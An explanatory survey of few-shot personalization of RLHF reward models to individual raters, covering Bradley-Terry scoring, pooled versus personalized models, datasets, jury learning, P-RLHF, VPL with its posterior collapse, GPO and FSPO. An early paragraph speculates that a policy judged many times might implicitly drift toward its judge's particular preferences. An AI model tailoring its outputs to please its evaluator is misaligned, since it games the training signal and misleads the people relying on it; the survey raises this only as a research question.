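# Few-shot personalization of reward models to individual raters

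## Reward models and the raters behind them

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers of large language models use these numbers as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The preferences come from raters, people who look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Papers also call them users, annotators or labelers. An ordinary reward model learns from all its raters at once and ignores who made which choice. Few-shot personalization adjusts the model to one rater using a small number of that rater's choices.

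Hardly anyone will label thousands of response pairs before using a chatbot, so a method that needs that many to personalize a reward model is of little practical use. The number of labels needed may also matter for the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses and learns from the reward. During training, the same judge may evaluate a policy's responses many thousands of times, whether that judge is a person, a reward model or another language model. If a few dozen comparisons are enough to identify one rater's preferences, a policy that receives far more verdicts might drift toward its judge's preferences, even without a description of the judge. This drift is implicit adaptation. How fast it would happen needs separate evidence, because policies and reward models learn from different signals.

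### From comparisons to a policy

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, describes the standard procedure on the narrow task of summarizing Reddit posts. The researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current policy, and asked human evaluators to pick the better of two summaries of the same post. They used these choices to train a reward model to predict the log odds that a given summary is the better one. They then trained the policy to increase its reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The cycle can repeat with new summaries from the improved policy, and the same evaluator may take part in several rounds.

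One such pick is a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, links comparisons to scores. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2,

P(y1 preferred) = sigmoid(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores y1 at 2.0 and y2 at 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that the rater picks y1 is sigmoid(1), or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.50, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

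Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks y1 and 1.31 if the rater picks y2. The gradient on the score gap is almost three times as large for y2, the less probable pick, and acts in the opposite direction. Over many comparisons, the gradients balance when the gap makes the predicted frequency of each pick match the observed one.

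Once the reward model exists, RLHF trains the policy π to maximize R(x, π(x)), in the notation of *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). Developers can also leave the policy's weights unchanged and use best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates several candidate answers and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) did this with human volunteers in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* because they could not fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o. They generated a large pool of responses and selected the one that best fitted each volunteer's learned preferences. Such a system can suit a rater very well even though its policy has learned nothing about that rater, so personalized output alone does not show that the policy has been personalized.

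### What pooling does to disagreement

A pooled reward model is trained on every rater's labels with the names removed. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with this approach using a subjective question to which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that cannot tell people apart can either always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Proportional sampling satisfies the person asking slightly less often overall, in 50.02% of cases (0.51² + 0.49²) against 51% for the majority rule.

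If 51% of raters always pick response y1 and the other 49% always pick y2, a Bradley-Terry model trained on unlimited pooled data will settle on a score gap of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. A population in which everyone is almost indifferent would produce the same gap, so firm disagreement and general indifference look alike without rater IDs. Barreto and colleagues compare the pooled model's assumption to imagining one user who holds the population's average preferences. Their remedy requires data collectors only to attach an anonymous rater ID to each label.

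The gain from knowing the rater can be calculated exactly. Let z be the probability that a particular rater prefers y1. A system that chooses without knowing the rater can satisfy them with probability max(E[z], 1 − E[z]), where E is the average over raters. A system that knows the rater can achieve E[max(z, 1 − z)], which is never smaller. In the 51/49 case, these probabilities are 0.51 and 1. The gain is smaller if half the raters prefer y1 with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.3. The average is then 0.55, and knowing the rater raises the success rate from 55% to 75%.

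If all raters lean the same way, the two quantities are equal and personalization gains nothing. It can even do harm, since Barreto and colleagues also show that a model able to tell raters apart may need more training examples to reach the same error. The benefit therefore depends on how much real people differ, which has to be measured. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) provides some evidence that they do differ. Individual users' rankings of language models had an average correlation with the pooled ranking of only 0.04 under Bradley-Terry scoring and 0.43 under Elo. Noise in short voting records would also lower such figures.

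### Seen and unseen raters

Training a separate reward model for each person avoids averaging across raters, but there is too little data from each person. Shenfeld and colleagues say a reward model usually needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. A personalized reward model, one whose score for a response depends on the rater, needs less data from each person because it shares most of what it learns across people and fits only a small part to each individual.

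Seen raters are those whose labels go into the shared training, and the model is tested on whether it predicts their choices on new prompts and responses. Unseen raters contribute nothing to that training. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines them as users who supply a few preference examples at test time. Fitting the trained model to those examples is called few-shot adaptation, where "few" means roughly 5 to 100 labels. In a claim such as "ten comparisons suffice", the number covers only the labels used for adaptation. It excludes the labels from other people that the model used to learn which differences in taste to look for, which can run to many thousands.

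How a study splits its data determines which claims its results can support. Cai and colleagues assign half the raters to a seen group and half to an unseen group, split each rater's labels equally between training and testing, and repeat the procedure with 20 random divisions. In Shenfeld and colleagues' final test set, the prompts are new to the model as well as the raters. They estimate the new raters' preferences from a calibration set that pairs those raters with prompts from training.

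### Measuring the fit

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model scores the rater's chosen response higher. Guessing yields 50%. Cai and colleagues compute it for each rater and average over raters, so a person with thousands of labels counts the same as a person with ten. The highest achievable accuracy for a human rater is below 100%, because people do not always repeat their own choices. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the rater's own consistency.

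AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the size of the score gaps as well as their sign. It is the probability that the model's gap (first score minus second score) is larger for a random test pair in which the rater picked the first response than for one in which the rater picked the second. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ordering is 1. AUC and accuracy can disagree, so an AUC of 0.80 in one paper is not equivalent to an accuracy of 80% in another. Suppose a model produces gaps of 2.0 and 0.5 on two pairs where the rater picked the first response, and gaps of 0.2 and −1.0 on two pairs where the rater picked the second. Accuracy is 75% because the gap of 0.2 has the wrong sign, but AUC is 1 because both gaps in the first group are larger than both gaps in the second.

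Win rate evaluates the generated text. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the personalized response to a baseline response. It depends on the baseline, the method used to generate text from the reward scores, and the judge, which in most simulated experiments is a language model simulating the rater. Shenfeld and colleagues report AUC alongside win rate to separate the quality of the reward model from the quality of the generation step. Win rate also depends on how ties are counted. With 50 wins, 25 losses and 25 ties, it is 67% if ties are excluded, as in the work of Jang and colleagues, and 62.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

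### The datasets

Five datasets supply most of the evidence on few-shot personalization. Only PRISM and Reddit TL;DR contain the choices of real people.

| Dataset | Raters | Number of raters | Labels per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | 1,500; 1,287 after filtering | About 6 dialogues, each with several rated responses |
| Reddit TL;DR | Real | 40 after filtering | About 3,750 pairs |
| P-SOUPS | Simulated by GPT-4 | 6 single preferences, forming 8 combinations | About 53,000 samples in total |
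| PersonalLLM | Simulated by mixing 10 reward models | Unlimited; the benchmark uses 1,000 test raters and 10,000 earlier ones | 5 per test rater, 50 per earlier rater |
| Attributes | Simulated by GPT-4o | 84 | 100, on the same pairs for everyone |

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and asked each to have six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two touching on their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider, which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100, and the conversation continued with the top-rated model, which offered two responses at each later turn. The ratings can be converted into pairwise comparisons, with six pairs from four rated opening answers and one more from each later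 turn. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so six of them can yield close to 50 comparisons before ties are removed. These are less informative than 50 comparisons on separate prompts, because many share a prompt and the later pairs come from a single model.

Reddit TL;DR, by contrast, has few annotators and many labels from each. It consists of the summary comparisons described earlier, with an ID for each annotator. Cai and colleagues dropped annotators with fewer than 50 labels, which left 40 people with about 3,750 pairs each. To imitate scarce feedback, they used only 100 or 150 pairs for each rater seen in training and 50 for each unseen rater. In PRISM, they kept only people with at least six dialogues, and halving each person's data leaves about three dialogues for adaptation.

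The simulated datasets differ mainly in where the raters' preferences come from. For P-SOUPS, Jang and colleagues wrote three pairs of opposed instructions, which asked for responses that were understandable to a schoolchild or only to a specialist, concise or exhaustive, and friendly or unfriendly. GPT-4 then chose between two responses according to one instruction at a time. For Attributes, Shenfeld and colleagues defined seven traits with two directions each, such as formal or informal, and gave every simulated rater two of them. The 21 possible pairs of traits, each with four combinations of directions, make 84 raters. GPT-4o then labeled the same 100 response pairs in the role of each rater.

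*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) simulates raters without written personas. Zollo and colleagues collected eight responses from strong language models to each of 10,402 open-ended prompts and scored each response with ten existing reward models. Each simulated rater has a random set of weights on the ten scores and prefers the response with the highest weighted sum. One parameter of the random draw controls how much the raters differ. At low values each rater nearly copies one of the ten models, and at high values the raters converge on the same preferences. Zollo and colleagues offer these raters as a testing ground for methods, without claiming that they portray human behavior faithfully.

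A dataset's name does not always identify the raters in an experiment. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues needs different people to judge the same pairs, but PRISM participants chose their own topics and so judged different pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o play the 1,500 participants from their survey profiles and label new pairs, producing about 110,000 labels, so their "PRISM" results describe simulated raters. Dong and colleagues keep only the five most prolific TL;DR annotators, and their PersonalLLM raters are eight individual reward models rather than weighted mixes.

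Neither real dataset has many people with many labels each. TL;DR has enough labels per person to measure how accuracy grows as they accumulate, but it covers only 40 people and one task. PRISM covers a broad population but has only a few dialogues per person. Simulation can provide many raters with many labels each, but those raters never contradict themselves. In P-SOUPS and Attributes, the researchers also generated the responses from the same traits that define the raters, so the responses in each pair differ on the traits the raters use to choose. A model should therefore learn more from a few of these labels than from a few labels by a person whose reasons nobody specified in advance.

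## Models that take the rater's identity as an input

One way to personalize a reward model is to give it the rater's ID along with the text, so that training can link each ID to that person's choices. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) set out this approach for toxic online comments, which raters score one at a time. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) then tried simpler versions on eight language datasets, and *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) built a version for comparisons of language model responses. The change from scores to comparisons matters because some of what a model learns from an ID about a person's scores doesn't help predict which of two responses they prefer.

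### Jury learning step by step

A standard toxicity classifier learns the majority label for each comment. In jury learning, whoever runs the classifier decides whose views count by choosing the makeup of an imaginary 12-person jury, such as six women and six men. The system then predicts how individual raters from the dataset would score a new comment, with no further work from the raters.

Each prediction starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers a model learns to represent a text, a group or a person. The text embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets. Group embeddings represent traits the rater reported, such as gender, race and political affiliation. The rater embedding, which Gordon and colleagues call an annotator embedding, is specific to one person and can capture how that person differs from others with the same traits.

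A Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems, joins these embeddings into one long list, x₀. Its deep part is an ordinary neural network. Its cross part is a stack of layers that multiply features together, and in the current version of the design each layer computes

x₍l+1₎ = x₀ ⊙ (W x₍l₎ + b) + x₍l₎,

where x₍l₎ is the output of layer l, W and b are that layer's learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Because of the multiplication, the effect of a rater can depend on the text. A network that only added a rater term to a text term would raise or lower all of a rater's scores by the same amount. With products, the same person can score insults high and profanity low.

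Gordon and colleagues trained the whole model for two passes through the data, then froze BERTweet and trained the rest for eight more. Language models like BERTweet overfit after a few passes, while the new embeddings start from random values and need more training.

The trained network outputs one toxicity score for each rater. The system fills the 12 seats with randomly drawn raters, averages their predicted scores, and repeats this for 100 juries. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages, a procedure called median-of-means. If five juries averaged 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.6, the verdict would be 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the highest average were 1.3 instead of 2.6. Sixteen content moderators composed their own juries, and on average 13.6% of the resulting decisions differed from those of a standard classifier.

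### What the rater's ID adds

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) provided the data, which contains 107,620 comments, each scored from 0 to 4 by five people out of a pool of 17,280. Nearly all raters labeled exactly 20 comments, and the rest labeled more. Each block of 20 comments was scored by the same five people, so most pairs of raters have no comment in common, and the model can relate them only through similar texts. A rater embedding has 32 numbers, more than the typical rater's 20 labels. The model can still learn the embeddings because all raters share the network that uses them, and it trains on more than 500,000 labels.

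Gordon and colleagues measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a rater's predicted and actual score, on 5,000 held-out comments with 24,545 labels. BERTweet with no information about the rater had an error of 0.90. The jury learning network had an error of 0.81 when given only the rater's group traits and 0.61 when also given the rater's ID.

The drop from 0.81 to 0.61 is the cleaner comparison because those two models differ only in whether they use the rater's ID, whereas the drop from 0.90 to 0.81 also involves a change of architecture. The improvement from adding the ID shows that people who report the same traits label differently, and consistently enough to help predict their scores on new comments. The ID accounts for 0.20 of the total reduction of 0.29, so demographic traits would be a poor substitute for a person's own labels.

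The test comments were new to the model, but each rater's embedding had already been fitted to that rater's other labels. The figure of 0.61 therefore applies to raters seen in training. For a new rater whose traits are known, 0.81 is a better guide, because that model doesn't use rater IDs.

### Severity disappears in a comparison

A model may predict a rater's scores with less error because it has learned what the person objects to, or only because it has learned that the person gives high scores to everything. The latter tendency is called severity, and a model can capture it with one number per rater. Gordon and colleagues note that adding a fixed positive or negative offset for each rater makes a toxicity model far more accurate on individual labels. They do not report an offset-only model on their own test, so it is unknown how much of the 0.20 reduction in error comes from severity.

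Severity is also easy to learn. If a rater's scores scatter around the shared prediction by about one point, averaging the deviations over 20 labels gives an estimate of the rater's severity with a standard error of about 0.22 points (1/√20).

To see what happens in a comparison, write rater u's score for response y to prompt x as

s_u(x, y) = r(x, y) + b_u + d_u(x, y),

where r is the score common to all raters, b_u is the rater's severity and d_u is the rater's particular reaction to this response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores:

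s_u(x, y1) − s_u(x, y2) = [r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)] + [d_u(x, y1) − d_u(x, y2)].

The term b_u has canceled. Suppose the shared model predicts toxicity scores of 2 and 1 for two comments. A strict rater gives 3 and 2, and a lenient rater gives 1 and 0. The shared model is off by one point on all four labels, and adding one offset per rater reduces the error to zero. Pairwise accuracy doesn't improve, because the shared model already scored the first comment as more toxic, as both raters did.

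The same holds for an offset that varies with the prompt, such as extra strictness about politics, because both responses answer the same prompt. If a rater only stretches or compresses the scale, the predicted probabilities change but the preferred response does not. A rater ID can improve pairwise accuracy only if the model learns something about d_u.

The toxicity data contain evidence that raters differ both in severity and in what they object to. Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait shifts the odds that a person rates a random comment at least moderately toxic. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who consider religion very important as for people who consider it unimportant, and 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content. These are differences in severity, averaged over comments. Raters also disagreed about what was wrong with a comment, which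 an offset cannot account for. Among comments that all five raters considered toxic, only 0.4% received identical categories (insult, threat, profanity and so on) from all five.

Deng and colleagues test more directly how much severity and similar habits contribute. Alongside a learned embedding for each rater, they tried an "annotation embedding", which averages the labels a rater gave to other examples and ignores the texts, so it records only how often the rater uses each label. The table gives accuracy for BERT base, a small language model, on two of their datasets. Raters scored sentiment on a five-point scale in the first, and picked the funnier of two texts or declared a tie in the second.

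| Information used | Sentiment ratings | Humor comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label overall, no text | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Rater's own most common label, no text | 49.5% | 45.7% |
| Text only | 47.1% | 54.3% |
| Text and average of the rater's past labels | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Text and learned rater embedding | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Text and both embeddings | 64.6% | 53.9% |

On sentiment, always guessing a rater's most common label works better than a model that reads the text but doesn't know the rater. Most of the best model's gain is available from labeling habits alone, since averages of a rater's past labels provide 15.8 of the 17.5 points. The influence of these averages can vary with the text, so they aren't just a fixed offset for each rater.

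On humor, the largest gain is 3.9 points. Part of that gain may reflect how readily each rater declares a tie rather than their sense of humor, because this personal threshold doesn't cancel. The contrast between the two tasks fits the algebra, but it does not prove that severity explains the gap, because the tasks differ in more than their label format. It is still a reason to doubt that reward models will improve as much as jury learning did.

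### Rater embeddings for comparisons

Li and colleagues call their method personalized RLHF, or P-RLHF. Each rater i has an embedding

e_i = e₀ + o_i,

where e₀ is common to everyone and o_i is the rater's own adjustment. In most of their experiments the embedding consists of ten vectors, each the size of the vector that represents one word piece inside the language model. The model processes these ten vectors before the prompt, as though they were extra words, a technique called soft prompting.

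For reward models, Li and colleagues also describe a simpler design. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of features h(x, y), and the reward is the sum of those features weighted by the rater's embedding, here a single vector. The score gap is then

r(x, y1, i) − r(x, y2, i) = (e₀ + o_i) · (h(x, y1) − h(x, y2)).

A severity offset cancels when one response's score is subtracted from the other's, but o_i remains because it multiplies the difference between the responses. For example, if a feature tracks length, a rater who likes short answers can have a negative weight on it.

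Training uses each comparison twice. With y1 as the response the rater chose and 0 as a generic ID that stands for nobody in particular, the loss is

−α log sigmoid(r(x, y1, i) − r(x, y2, i)) − (1 − α) log sigmoid(r(x, y1, 0) − r(x, y2, 0)).

The first term fits the rater who made the choice. The second trains the generic embedding e₀ on everyone's labels, which amounts to a pooled reward model inside the personalized one. The weight α balances the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

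The second term is necessary because the first cannot determine e₀. Adding any vector to e₀ and subtracting it from every o_i leaves all the seen raters' embeddings unchanged, so at α = 1 many different values of e₀ fit the data equally well. Consequently, when Li and colleagues set α to 1, accuracy with the generic embedding fluctuated wildly during training, although accuracy on seen raters rose from 91.0% to 93.5%.

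These figures come from a controlled experiment on Reddit TL;DR. Li and colleagues replaced the real choices of the ten most prolific raters with simulated ones, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. They then trained a policy on these choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy's probabilities to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. A comparison counts as correct if training raised the preferred summary's probability, relative to the starting model, more than the other summary's.

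Ordinary DPO reached 58.9% on the ten raters seen in training and 25.1% on the three who liked short summaries. P-RLHF reached 91.0% and 94.4% on the same groups. On raters absent from training, the two methods scored about the same, at 55.4% and 55.3%. The longer summary wins in about 64% of these raters' comparisons, so no method that ignores the rater could have exceeded that figure by judging length.

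The model learned a preference with two possible values from 23,299 training comparisons, about 2,300 from each of the ten seen raters. The experiment shows that a model can use rater IDs to distinguish people with opposite preferences, but not that it can do so from a few labels. For the three raters who preferred short summaries, the trained policy took that preference to an extreme and wrote empty summaries, although the training data contained none.

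### Writing the ID into the prompt

A simpler option is to put the rater's ID before the prompt and train an otherwise ordinary reward model. Dong and colleagues tested this design, which they call a conditional reward model, alongside the reward-model version of P-RLHF. On P-SOUPS, whose simulated raters hold opposite preferences, the conditional model failed to learn the individual preferences, and more training data did not help. Of the methods they tested, P-RLHF was the most accurate on raters seen in training.

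Deng and colleagues also found that adding the rater's ID as text lowered accuracy in most cases across six language models. With BERT base, accuracy fell from 47.1% to 39.2% on sentiment ratings and from 54.3% to 52.1% on humor comparisons.

A typed ID and a P-RLHF embedding carry the same information, and both enter the model ahead of the text. A likely explanation for the difference in results is how language models process numbers. The model breaks an ID such as 1023 into pieces that already have meanings from pretraining and also occur in other people's IDs. It must learn to undo those associations before it can tell raters apart. P-RLHF instead trains a separate set of numbers for each person and starts everyone from a common e₀. When Li and colleagues removed e₀ from the individual embeddings, accuracy on seen raters rose more slowly in training and ended about two points lower.

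### What an unseen rater requires

An ID gives a model no information about a rater whose labels it has never trained on. If the ID is entered as text, the new string may happen to resemble those of seen raters and shift the prediction toward their preferences. The developer has to leave the ID out or train the shared weights further on the new rater's labels. Jury learning can fall back on group traits. P-RLHF handles new raters most systematically, since it uses e₀ for anyone unknown and can add a written description of the person if available. Without that description, the new rater gets the predictions of a pooled model.

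Using an unfitted rater embedding can make a model less accurate than using no embedding. Deng and colleagues trained on 70% of the raters and tested on the other 30%. Accuracy on the sentiment dataset was 37.9% with both embeddings and 43.9% with text alone. On the other four datasets, the embeddings did not improve accuracy and lowered it by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

Once a new rater has provided some comparisons, a developer could freeze the shared model and fit only that person's embedding. In the TL;DR experiment, Li and colleagues used GPT-J, a language model whose word vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so a ten-vector embedding has about 41,000 numbers to fit. A few dozen comparisons would leave most of them undetermined. Li and colleagues also tried making each rater's embedding a weighted mix of five shared ones, which requires only five weights per person and was just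 as accurate on seen raters (91.1%). However, they used the generic embedding for unseen raters instead of fitting new ones, so they did not measure how many comparisons few-shot adaptation needs.

P-RLHF has no built-in way to use comparisons from a new rater, as Dong and colleagues found when they had 30 to 300 from each. As one workaround, they gave each new rater the reward model of the training rater with the most similar preferences, but this was only marginally better than the pooled model. Fitting an embedding or the shared weights instead would require a separate training run for each new rater. A model can avoid the extra training by taking the comparisons as input and inferring the rater from them.

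## Models that infer a rater from past comparisons

A network that infers a rater's preferences from past comparisons is trained on data from many people. For each person, it receives some of their comparisons and learns to predict their choices on other pairs. It can then use a new rater's comparisons to predict their other choices, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network learns how to adapt to a rater as well as what raters tend to like.

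### From comparisons to a latent vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, split this work between two networks. Their method goes by the initials VPL. An encoder reads a set C of one rater's labeled comparisons and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution over a vector z. The vector is latent, meaning that nobody observes it, and it stands for whatever sets this rater's preferences apart. The reward model takes a sample of z along with the prompt and response, and outputs a score r(x, y, z). Training maximizes

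E[log sigmoid(r(x, y1, z) − r(x, y2, z))] − β KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z)),

where y1 is the response the rater chose, q(z | C) is the encoder's distribution, E averages over samples of z from it, and p(z) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 that is the same for everyone.

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry log-likelihood with z as an extra input. The second is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from p(z). For one component of z with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is 0 if the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and about 2.3 if the mean is 2 and the variance is 0.25. Encoding a rater as unusual therefore increases the penalty, and improves the objective only if the predictions improve enough to outweigh that increase. When a rater's few labels leave z uncertain, the best distribution is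 wide.

For language, Poddar and colleagues convert each prompt-response pair into a vector with a pretrained language model. The encoder combines the two vectors in each comparison, and an attention layer merges the comparisons into one distribution over z. On larger datasets, they found they had to repeat each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different set of C comparisons from the same rater. This probably helps because z has to capture what those sets have in common.

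### Making reward scales comparable

Most simulated raters always choose the same way. For any rater who does, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between two scores widens, so the size of the gap depends on how training happened to go. Poddar and colleagues observed that different values of z gave rewards on vastly different scales.

When one policy trains on the rewards of many raters, these differences in scale let the raters with the largest rewards dominate its updates. The differences in scale also make it hard to find the responses on which raters differ most.

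The remedy is to replace each raw reward with the average probability that the response beats others from the dataset:

r′(x, y, z) = E over y′ of sigmoid(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)).

Suppose three responses have rewards of 10, 0 and −10 for one rater and 1, 0 and −1 for another. Comparing each response with the other two gives new rewards of about 1.0, 0.5 and 0 for the first rater, and 0.81, 0.5 and 0.19 for the second. The order is unchanged, but the first rater's range is now 1.6 times the second's instead of ten times. Poddar and colleagues tested this rescaling on simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. In a maze where raters preferred different destinations, policies trained on the rescaled rewards were more successful than those trained on the raw ones.

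### Accuracy with two or four kinds of rater

The main language experiments use UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. In one version, UF-P-2, each simulated rater chooses by either helpfulness or honesty. UF-P-4 adds raters who choose by instruction-following or truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues removed response pairs on which all types of rater agreed. The encoder received two to eight comparisons, drawn from a fixed pool of 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2 7B.

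With GPT-2, VPL was 74.8% accurate on UF-P-2, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four kinds of rater, VPL was 61.5% accurate and the pooled model 53.5%. VPL still did better than the pooled model when a quarter of the labels given to the encoder were flipped. When half were flipped, the labels contained no information and the two models did equally well. More comparisons improved accuracy even when many of them were wrong.

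These tests are easier than adapting to a person. After the filtering, the two types of rater disagree on nearly every pair, so a pooled model can do little better than chance, and the encoder only has to distinguish two known types. The fixed pool of questions also helps, because the encoder was trained on the same questions.

### When the latent vector carries no information

The objective doesn't force the reward model to use z. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL can ignore z. The encoder then outputs the same distribution for every rater, and VPL becomes equivalent to a pooled reward model. This is posterior collapse, a known problem in variational models where the posterior q(z | C) becomes the same as the prior p(z).

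Kim and Kim attribute the collapse partly to noisy, complex preferences that are hard to compress, and partly to the reward model's ability to predict many choices from the text alone. While z is still mostly noise, the reward model does better by giving it little weight. The encoder then gets little useful gradient, and the penalty pulls its output toward p(z). In their runs, the encoder's means and variances carried some information at first, but the means then drifted to about 0 and the variances to about 1.

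The KL penalty was small. Kim and Kim tried weights (β) from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Telling four equally common kinds of rater apart requires an average KL divergence of at least ln 4, or 1.39. At the largest weight, that adds about 0.00004 to the loss, and even a slight improvement in prediction would lower the loss by more than that. The collapse therefore looks more like a failure of training to find a better solution than a sign that the objective favors ignoring the rater.

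One way to detect collapse is to reverse every choice in a rater's comparisons and run the encoder again. In a working model on a simple dataset about pets, the mean of z changed sign and the variance stayed the same, while in a collapsed model neither changed. Kim and Kim also measure the share of z's components whose means vary between raters. On UF-P-4, that share was zero for VPL at every β they tried.

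Their fix, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), uses the reversal test during training, with a penalty that pushes the means for the original and reversed comparisons toward opposite signs. A series of invertible transformations then turns the Gaussian into a more flexible distribution. The resulting z scales and shifts the features of each response, so z can have more or less influence depending on how strong the evidence about the rater is. The table compares pairwise accuracy in the two studies.

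| Study | Data | Language model | Pooled | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues | UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 74.8% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues | UF-P-2 | Llama 2 7B | 47.2% | 76.4% | – |
| Poddar and colleagues | UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 61.5% | – |
| Kim and Kim | UF-P-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Kim and Kim | UF-P-2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
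| Kim and Kim | UF-P-4 | Llama 3.2 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Kim and Kim | UF-P-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The two sets of UF-P-2 results are hard to reconcile. A pooled model can't reach 62% if two equally common kinds of rater disagree on every pair, so Kim and Kim's data probably include pairs on which both kinds agree, or more raters of one kind than the other. That would leave less to gain from personalization. It also means the table doesn't show whether larger language models make collapse more likely.

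In Kim and Kim's UF-P-2 runs, about 90% of z's components varied between raters, yet VPL was no more accurate than the pooled model. An encoder can tell raters apart without improving predictions of their choices, so counting the components that vary can't replace comparing accuracy with a pooled baseline.

The flexible distribution seems to be the most important part of the repair. With Llama 3.1 8B on UF-P-4, accuracy stayed near 57% without it, reached 59.1% with it alone, and reached about 62% when Kim and Kim added either of the other two parts. SPL's advantage over the pooled model also shrinks when raters have made few comparisons. With Llama 3.2 3B, it fell from 4.5 points to 1.2 when each rater had only two to four.

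Two other papers show different ways VPL can fail. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) uses the term posterior collapse for runs on two simulated control tasks in which the encoder's means became undefined. This is a numerical failure, and a method that stops the model from ignoring the vector would not necessarily fix it. The variant in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) adds a term that depends only on z to the scores of options A and B. As the equation is written, z can represent a preference for whichever response comes first but not a preference for shorter answers, because the term doesn't depend on the responses' content.

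### Predicting preferences without a latent vector

A network can also predict a rater's next preference directly from earlier ones. *Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) does this with a small transformer that works alongside a language model. A "group" in GPO can be a country, a demographic group or a single person. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the language model's embedding of a prompt and response, and y is the group's preference score for that response.

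At each training step, Zhao and colleagues pick a group and divide its n examples at random into m context examples and n − m targets. The transformer sees the scores of the context examples and must predict those of the targets. It maximizes

Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, context), summed over the targets.

The number of context examples, m, varies from one training step to the next, so the same network learns to work with short and long contexts. The transformer receives no information about the order of the examples, so shuffling them doesn't change the prediction. The prediction for each target uses the context but not the other targets, so it doesn't depend on which other questions the developer asks at the same time. For a new group, the developer supplies some scored examples and runs the network once.

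Zhao and colleagues tested GPO on opinion surveys covering 14 countries and 22 demographic groups in the United States. The preference score for an answer was the share of the group that chose it. With 15 or 20 context examples from groups absent from training, GPO's predictions matched the real distributions of answers best, with an alignment score on average 7.1% higher than the next best method's on the US data and 8.4% higher on the international data. A separate reward model for each group, trained on the same few examples, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the group's answers, possibly because the reward model overfitted.

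Fifteen examples from a group carry more information than fifteen choices by one person, because each example summarizes many respondents' answers. Zhao and colleagues also tested GPO on individuals, which is closer to few-shot personalization. For each of 15 topics, they took 100 people who had answered 30 questions, trained GPO on 40 of those people, and used 12 answers from each of the other 60 to predict that person's remaining 18. GPO was consistently more accurate than the alternatives. But each person's 30 questions all concerned one topic, such as guns, and everyone chose from the same short list of answers. Zhao and colleagues explain how GPO could handle comparisons of responses, but leave tests on long responses to future work.

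### Putting the comparisons in the policy's prompt

VPL and GPO produce scores, which a developer must still use to train a policy or select its answers. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), short for few-shot preference optimization, trains the policy itself to use a rater's comparisons. The prompt contains several of the rater's comparisons followed by a new question, and training raises the probability of the answer that this rater prefers.

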